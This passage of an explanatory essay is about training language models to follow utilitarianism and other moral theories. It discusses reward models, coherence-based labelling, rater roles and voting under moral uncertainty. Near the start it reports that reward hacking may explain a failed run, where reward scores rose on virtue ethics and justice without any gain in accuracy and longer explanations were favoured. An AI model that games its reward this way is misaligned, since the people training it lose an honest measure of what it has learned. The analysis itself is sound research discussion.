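| Theory | Reward model prefers fine-tuned to untrained | Reward model prefers fine-tuned to reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 71.7% | 70.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| Utilitarianism | 69.1% | 74.4% |
| Deontology | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Justice | 73.7% | 51.6% |

Reinforcement learning was meant to raise the reward model's scores, but it did not do so for utilitarianism, commonsense morality or deontology. For these theories, the reward model usually scored the fine-tuned model's answers higher than those of the model trained with reinforcement learning. Reward hacking is a better explanation for virtue ethics and justice, where the scores recovered but accuracy did not. Those are also the two theories whose reward models gave higher scores to longer explanations.

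A simpler possibility is that reinforcement learning barely changed the untrained model. Both versions scored within about 1.5 percentage points of it on all five theories, although their rewards came from different sources. This could happen if training started from the untrained model by mistake, or if a penalty kept the policy close to it. An easy way to test this would be to measure accuracy just before reinforcement learning began and the average reward during it.

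Another problem is that Gemini chose the more persuasive and fitting explanation, while the accuracy figures measure whether the final answer was right. Even if training had worked, the model could have learned to write better utilitarian explanations without choosing correctly more often. The study therefore shows that this training run failed, but gives little evidence about whether AI feedback can teach a theory.

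### Labels from a model's own consistency

A developer can also do without a constitution and look for the labels that a pretrained model finds most coherent. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call their method Internal Coherence Maximization. It gives a set of labels the score

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

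where α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model can predict each of three labels from the others with 90% confidence, the sum is −0.32. If it can do so with only 60% confidence, the sum is −1.53. Labels that reflect a single idea the model already has are easier to predict from one another, so they score higher. The second part penalises contradictions, such as calling A better than B and B better than A.

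Checking every possible set of labels would take too long, so the program starts with about eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a poor start. The developer then trains the model on the final labels.

This worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels in a test of which chatbot answers were more helpful and harmless. But it fails when the developer wants a standard the model wouldn't apply without being told. Wen and colleagues tested it on pairs of poems, always counting the one that mentioned the sun as better. They asked only which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing.

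Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied the method to moral questions, including samples from four parts of ETHICS. The results were weakest on utilitarianism. For Mistral 7B, a small open model, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on utilitarianism. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B improved from 76% to 82% on utilitarianism.

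Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for different people. That can't be the reason, because the utilitarian examples in ETHICS only involve judging which of two situations is more pleasant for one person. The wording may have contributed. In their sample prompt, which gives two accounts of playing hide-and-seek with a younger brother, the question is which is "more useful", but the model has to label as true or false the claim that the first is "more pleasant". An afternoon that tires a child out for his nap is arguably more useful, while the one where he giggled is presumably ranked higher in the dataset.

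Coherence alone is no reason to expect utilitarian labels, since other moral views can be just as consistent. If a developer asks which act is right, the method will probably find whichever view of right and wrong the model predicts most easily. That is more likely to be common opinion than utilitarianism. Asking which act a utilitarian would choose might work better, since pretraining data includes a lot of writing about utilitarianism.

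The developer could also build the theory into the list of contradictions. Utilitarianism implies, for example, that killing one person to save five is right if and only if letting one die to save five is right, other things equal. A set of labels that accepted one and rejected the other would lose points. This would penalise omission bias directly, although the developer would need enough such rules to exclude other consistent views.

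### What a judge inherits from earlier training

All these methods use a model that has already learned something about right and wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes this explicit for methods based on consistency by treating the pretrained model as the prior, or starting assumption, that determines which labels count as simple. The training involves no raters, but the prior comes from text people wrote, which includes their moral opinions.

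In the first stage of Constitutional AI, a chatbot already trained on human ratings of helpfulness rewrites answers. The judge in the second stage is usually a pretrained model, but the version that reasons before answering uses the chatbot. The choice of judge could matter for utilitarianism, because Cheung and colleagues found strong omission bias in Meta's chatbot but not in the pretrained model behind it. A pretrained judge might therefore be less inclined to favour inaction, but it might also be worse at following a complicated principle.

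The participant in the project with a utilitarian constitution suspected that the rewriting model's own guidelines had influenced its rewrites. That seems likely, since other chatbots often refused to write the criticisms. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues' judge had a more obvious potential source of bias, because Gemini was comparing its own explanations with another model's.

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so its earlier training can affect the result even if every label is correct. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score single-word answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while those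 built on Gemma tended to favour words about love and relationships. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference.

Christian and colleagues then trained reward models on both, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank early in training but never disappeared. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a third family of models, Qwen, still differed from the other two. Liking the word "freedom" is very different from rejecting utilitarianism, so these results don't show how much a reward model's moral verdicts depend on its starting point. But they are a reason to train reward models from more than one base model and compare the results, particularly when there are few labels.

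Before using a judge's labels, a developer can test the judge on the same kind of cases that would show whether a trained model had learned the theory. Each case states the outcomes and their probabilities, only one feature changes from one case to the next, and some cases should have a utilitarian answer that most people dislike. Human raters could take the test after reading the guidelines. A judge that gets these cases wrong will probably do worse when it also has to estimate the consequences.

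## When raters and the theory disagree, which should give way?

A self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill three people crossing the road, and if it swerves, it will kill one person standing on the pavement. Utilitarianism favours swerving, other things equal, but suppose 14 of 20 raters choose to stay on course, having understood the question and the casualty figures. Better instructions won't settle this disagreement. Surveys of similar cases suggest that most real raters would choose to swerve, but most people do reject some of utilitarianism's other verdicts.

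If the developer only wants a machine that follows utilitarianism, the 14 labels are errors. But the developer might be wrong to want such a machine, because the raters might be right where they disagree with the theory.

### The case for overruling the raters

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thinks that many moral intuitions are left over from evolution and shouldn't count against a theory. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he describes an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people judge a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and come to no harm. Most people quickly call this wrong, give reasons that the story has already ruled out, and keep their verdict when those reasons fail.

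Singer gives a similar account of the footbridge case. For most of human history, violence meant hitting, pushing or strangling someone at close range, so people evolved a strong emotional reaction to it, but not to throwing a railway switch. He thinks this explains why people will divert a trolley but won't push a man in front of it, but that it gives no reason to judge pushing worse. He attributes the judgement that one death is a lesser tragedy than five to reason instead.

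Joshua Greene, whose brain-scanning experiments Singer relies on, argues in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* that deontologists are rationalising their feelings. He imagines a friend, Alice, who explains her verdict on every date by the person's wit or self-absorption, yet has only ever liked people who are at least six foot four. You can conclude that height is behind her choices without refuting any of her reasons. In his view, deontologists likewise offer elaborate theories of rights and duties that happen to forbid what people already find upsetting. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if evolved feelings matched moral truths that reason could discover independently. He accepts that utilitarian judgements probably involve emotion too, but of a kind that people can weigh, whereas the emotion behind deontological judgements works like an alarm.

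Even if all this is right, it doesn't obviously apply to the swerving car. Turning a steering wheel is more like throwing a switch than like pushing someone, so on Greene's account it shouldn't provoke a strong emotional response. A developer who wanted to dismiss the 14 raters' judgements would need another explanation, such as omission bias, and would then have to show that treating acts and omissions differently is a mistake.

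### Berker's reply

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argues that the brain scans contribute nothing to the best version of this argument. Being emotional doesn't make a judgement unreliable. Calling the emotion a crude shortcut assumes that we already know the right answers, which the two sides dispute. An evolutionary origin doesn't favour either side, since the capacity for utilitarian judgement presumably evolved too. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments raise problems even for stating what it means to align AI with values.

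According to Berker, the best version of the neuroscientific argument against deontology is that deontological intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, such as how close the killer is to the victim. But the claim that closeness is irrelevant is itself a moral intuition, and it doesn't depend on neuroscience. It is also doubtful that closeness explains the intuitions. In a case devised by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in a trolley's path, and pushing it will carry them to safety but crush a bystander. Kamm judges the push permissible, even though it is violence at close range. Deontologists can object in turn that utilitarian intuitions leave out something relevant, such as the fact that a gain to one person doesn't compensate another for a loss.

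Berker also disputes some of the evidence. Singer emphasised a finding that people who approved of pushing took longer to answer, which seemed to show reasoning overcoming a feeling. But the averages included cases such as pushing a hated boss off a building, which almost everyone rejects at once. When Greene's team removed such cases, no reliable difference remained. In notes on the paper, Greene calls Berker's discussion of the science "extremely misleading" and complains that it never cites much of the most relevant evidence. Berker's main point doesn't depend on who is right, because knowing what causes a judgement doesn't tell us whether the cause is morally relevant.

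A developer can still discount a rater's answer when it depends on a factor that both sides agree is irrelevant. For example, the answer might change if the options appear in a different order, or if the scene is mirrored so that a left swerve becomes a right one. But they disagree about whether the distinction between acting and not acting matters, so they can't agree to discount an answer for relying on it.

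Some apparent moral disagreements are about facts. Berker cites a later study by Greene and colleagues in which people who thought pushing was wrong also tended to doubt that it would certainly save the five. A rater may similarly doubt that a swerving car will miss the three pedestrians. That rater should give way to good evidence about crashes, whatever the right moral theory is.

### When a judgement counts against a theory

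The political philosopher John Rawls gave moral judgements a larger role. In his method of reflective equilibrium, a person starts with their moral judgements and looks for a plausible theory that fits them. Where the two conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the judgements and the theory agree.

Someone who thinks the car should stay on course because a driver must never steer at a bystander might still approve of swerving if staying on course would kill 300 people. Their principle would then need an exception for large numbers, and they would have to say how large and why three people are too few. If they find a principle they can accept, their first judgement counts against utilitarianism, but it gives way if they decide that no reason supports it.

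Singer objects that this method treats intuitions like observations in science. A scientific theory has to explain the observations, but a moral theory has to guide what we do, and it could be right even if it contradicted most of what we now believe. Defenders of the method prefer a wide version, in which a person must also consider arguments against our intuitions, including Singer's own. Singer accepts this version but thinks it hardly amounts to a distinctive method. That seems too harsh, because the wide version still requires him to explain why "five deaths are worse than one" deserves more trust than the intuitions he rejects.

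Even on Rawls's view, an ordinary preference label is poor evidence against a theory. He relied on considered judgements, and set aside those that people make hesitantly, when upset or when they stand to gain. A paid rater usually picks an option without giving a reason, without seeing what the choice implies for other cases and without a chance to revise it.

A developer could get closer to considered judgements by showing raters a principle that fits their choices and a case where it gives an answer they dislike, then letting them revise either the principle or their judgement about the case. Reflection doesn't guarantee reliable judgements, since order and wording still influenced philosophers. But if the 14 raters still objected to the swerve after reflecting, a utilitarian would find their objection harder to dismiss than one from a quick vote.

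### Three roles for raters

How a developer should treat the 14 labels also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the developer's judgement to cases that the developer has no time to decide. They can provide evidence about some fact, possibly a moral one, or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning their decision gives the developer a reason to comply even if the developer thinks it is wrong. The table applies these roles to the swerving car.

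| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the answers | What to do with a 14–6 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's view | People who answer test cases as the developer would | Which action best fits our policy? | Compare them with the developer's answers | Treat it as error and correct it |
| Give evidence of what is right | People with good moral judgement | Given what you know, which action is right? | See whether raters agree independently | Count the majority as some evidence |
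| Give evidence of public opinion | A representative sample | Would most people accept this swerve? | Check that the sample is representative | Record 70% against |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Should cars be allowed to swerve here? | Check that the process was fair | Apply a fair decision rule, such as a majority vote |

Coyne finds all three roles in published work. His example of extension is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human feedback. The researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and generally rejected applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic instead let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement, which Coyne classes as evidence. His example of authority is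 jury learning, a method in which the developer chooses which groups of people should decide a case and in what proportions.

Agreement between raters is a good sign when they are all trying to find the same answer, whether that is the developer's view or a fact. But raters meant to represent a divided public should disagree about as often as the public does. If 70% of people oppose a swerve and 30% support it, two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A panel whose members agreed 95% of the time would not represent that public, and a developer who removed dissenters to raise agreement would exclude the minority's view.

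The driving experiment mixes these roles. Mbrice and colleagues chose raters with no training in moral philosophy so that their answers would reflect ordinary intuition. That suits a study of public opinion, though two raters are far too few for one. But the researchers measured the car's accuracy against the codebook, which makes sense only if the raters were supposed to extend it. They had even justified using human feedback by arguing that a simple rule to minimise casualties misses much of human moral intuition. The agreement statistic they failed to keep was for the graders, a separate group for whom agreement was the right check because they were applying the codebook's written rule to each scenario.

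Coyne calls this kind of design self-defeating because features meant for one role undermine another. The clearest case is combining extension with authority. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with the company can't claim that the public made the decision. That claim would also shift responsibility for deaths onto people who had little control over the car.

Coyne chooses between the roles by asking what could make an answer correct. The question of how many people a crash will kill has a factual answer, so raters should be giving evidence. If reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing independent settles the matter, the developer can use extension or authority. A company's rights over its own product are a reason to use extension for matters like a chatbot's tone, and extension also makes it clear who is responsible. This property argument seems much weaker for a car, because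 pedestrians never chose the product.

Coyne recommends splitting a task into separate questions, each with its own raters. Crash experts could estimate how many people each action would kill, and a representative panel could decide whether the car should be allowed to swerve. A utilitarian would accept the experts' role but might not accept the panel's, since the panel could choose the action that kills more people.

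### Should a developer install any single theory?

There is a case for giving the public a say even if the public is wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main challenge is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the true principles. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise on similar grounds the popular goals of making AI follow human intentions and making it helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both goals leave too much undecided, and that neither takes seriously the need to justify how a system operates. By this standard, building utilitarianism into a machine could wrong the person on the pavement even if the theory were true, because that person might reasonably reject it and had no say.

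Fair principles could well differ from utilitarian ones. In an essay on justice, Gabriel argues that AI in some settings must support citizens' rights, with particular attention to its effects on the worst-off. Utilitarianism gives the welfare of the worst-off no extra weight, though it often favours helping them because they have more to gain.

Training on raters' preferences doesn't necessarily make a model's moral answers legitimate. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that where people reasonably disagree, crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI provide neither enough reason to think a controversial answer is correct nor enough political legitimacy to impose it.

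A utilitarian can reply that the car has to do something, and that staying on course isn't neutral. If the disputed case happened 100 times, staying on course would kill 300 people and swerving would kill 100. Deferring to the panel would therefore lead to 200 more deaths, and those 200 people have claims too. People also disagree about what counts as fair, so a fair process still relies on contested moral ideas.

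Utilitarians can also support a public process, because if people refused to buy cars with an imposed rule, or persuaded governments to ban them, more people might die than the rule would save. But their support would end if a company could install the rule secretly and save more lives. That is when people who value legitimacy for its own sake would most want the protection of a public process. Neither side can answer the other by pointing to consequences, because they disagree about whether anything else matters.

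If people agreed on principles, someone would still have to decide how to interpret them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to evidence that stated principles conflict, or favour neither answer, in a substantial share of preference-labelling data. Even the single principle a utilitarian might propose in response, "produce the most well-being", needs interpretation, for example when a choice is between one death and several serious injuries.

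### Are preferences the right target?

Developers who don't want to impose a theory often try to satisfy people's combined preferences instead. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a mistake too, because people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and may not trade one value off against another at a fixed rate.

Suppose someone can't decide between a job near their parents and a more interesting one abroad. Often, an extra $100 a year for one job wouldn't settle it. A reward model has to give each job a score, but no pair of scores captures this attitude. If the scores were equal, the $100 would break the tie, and if they were unequal, one job would already be ahead.

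Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that combined preferences may not track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake. A self-driving car would be held to the standards of a good driver, which might include never mounting the pavement. An AI system that allocates kidneys would have different standards.

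A utilitarian can accept much of this. A fixed rule may do more good than case-by-case calculation if it lets pedestrians predict what cars will do. But the utilitarian would keep the rule only while it did more good than the alternatives. If a ban on mounting the pavement caused more deaths than its predictability prevented, the utilitarian would say that the stakeholders should change it and would be wrong to refuse.

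The objection that some values can't be exchanged is harder to answer, because utilitarianism needs a single scale of well-being. Utilitarians can reply that people have to choose between these values anyway, and that their choices imply a rate of exchange. That reply is weak if people invent the rate while choosing, since a different question might then produce a different rate. The problem hardly arises for the swerving car, where the outcomes differ only in how many people die, but it is much more serious for a system that has to weigh health against friendship or freedom.

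### Acting on more than one theory

A developer who is unsure which moral theory is right could build that uncertainty into the machine. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gives each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, and a function that scores every action. The simplest method multiplies each theory's score for an action by the theory's credence and adds the results.

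In their version of the trolley problem, the utilitarian score is minus the number of people harmed. The deontological score counts only people the machine harms by intervening. For the swerving car, that makes the utilitarian scores −1 for swerving and −3 for staying on course, and the deontological scores −1 and 0. With 40% credence in utilitarianism and 60% in deontology, swerving gets

0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × (−1) = −1,

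and staying on course gets 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 0 = −1.2, so the car swerves. But nothing in either theory fixes the size of the deontological unit. If its scores were ten times as large, swerving would get −6.4 and the car would stay on course.

The choice of unit can determine the decision. Mbrice and colleagues defined an optional Kantian penalty of −100 for swerving into a pedestrian, which is off by default. If a developer added it to a utilitarian penalty of one point per casualty, the car would swerve into a pedestrian only when doing so prevented a net total of more than 100 casualties.

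Ecoffet and Lehman therefore try voting systems that don't depend on the original units. In Nash voting, each theory is represented by a sub-agent that learns how to use a fixed budget of votes, and the system multiplies the votes it casts by the theory's credence. In a single decision, each sub-agent puts all its votes on its preferred action, so the theory with the higher credence always wins, whether three lives are at stake or three million. When the same budget had to cover two decisions, and the stakes of the second were unknown, the sub-agents learned to save votes for decisions where their theory had more at stake.

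Nash voting also misses compromises. In another test, the machine could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. Utilitarianism ranked pushing first, deontology ranked it last, and both ranked diverting second. Nash voting essentially never chose to divert, even when the credences were nearly equal.

Their alternative, variance voting, rescales the theories so that their scores vary by the same amount on average. For each case, the program subtracts a theory's average score across the available actions, then divides by the square root of the theory's average variance over all the cases the machine encounters. The variance must be averaged over all the cases because, if the program rescaled each two-option case separately, every theory with a preference would have the same gap between its options, and the number of lives would again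 make no difference.

Suppose half the cases have three people ahead and half have eleven, always with one on the pavement. The utilitarian gaps in favour of swerving are 2 and 10, and the typical spread is √13, or about 3.6. The deontological gap against swerving is always 1, with a spread of 0.5. The table's last column adds a third option that harms hundreds of people. Ecoffet and Lehman call this option "doomsday" and score it at −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology.

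| People ahead | Rescaled utilitarian gap | Rescaled deontological gap | Credence in utilitarianism needed to swerve | Credence needed with doomsday option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 2 | 78% | 94% |
| 11 | 2.77 | 2 | 42% | 76% |

The method responds to the stakes, since the car needs less credence in utilitarianism to swerve when more lives are at risk. It also found the compromise that Nash voting missed. But the last column shows a serious fault, which is that making doomsday available raises the credence needed to swerve, even though neither theory would ever choose it. The doomsday option greatly widens the spread of the utilitarian scores, so the rescaling shrinks the difference between three deaths and one to almost nothing. Nash voting doesn't have this problem in the same test. Ecoffet and Lehman expect every method to have some fault of this kind, because of results like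 Arrow's theorem.

Rescaling also doesn't show how much a broken duty matters compared with a death. It assumes that each theory's scores should vary by the same amount, much as economists put different people's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. A utilitarian could object that more is at stake under some theories than others. Some deontologists would object to giving a prohibition any finite score, because enough lives could then outweigh it. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that researchers might find a common scale by asking experts either to give scores directly or to say which action is right under moral uncertainty.

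Ecoffet and Lehman suggest taking the credences from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of stakeholders. In a survey, raters would judge theories instead of cases. If their answers gave utilitarianism a credence of 30%, a car using variance voting would stay on course in both cases in the table. But the same people might choose to swerve if asked directly about the car with eleven pedestrians ahead. A developer would then have to decide whether the raters' views about theories or about the case should count for more.
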